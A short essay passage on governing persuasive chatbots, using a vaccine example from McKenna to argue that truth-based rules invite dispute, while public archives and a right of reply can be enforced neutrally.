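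Few people would agree on which companies or governments deserve that trust. McKenna gives the example of a new vaccine that regulators have approved and health officials promote with persuasive chatbots. Even if everyone accepted that such chatbots may be used only to tell people the truth for their own good, someone who thinks the vaccine does more harm than good would say the officials were breaking the rule. The argument about vaccines would then become an argument about chatbots as well.

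This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to enforce Plato's duties directly, because the dispute is about who knows the truth and who cares for the listener. It matters less for common hearing and the right of reply, though McKenna doesn't make this comparison. People who disagree about a vaccine can still agree that each side should be able to see what the other has been telling parents. An official could enforce a rule that every message goes into a public archive without deciding who is right, just as the man working the water clock in an Athenian court didn't need to know whether the defendant was guilty.
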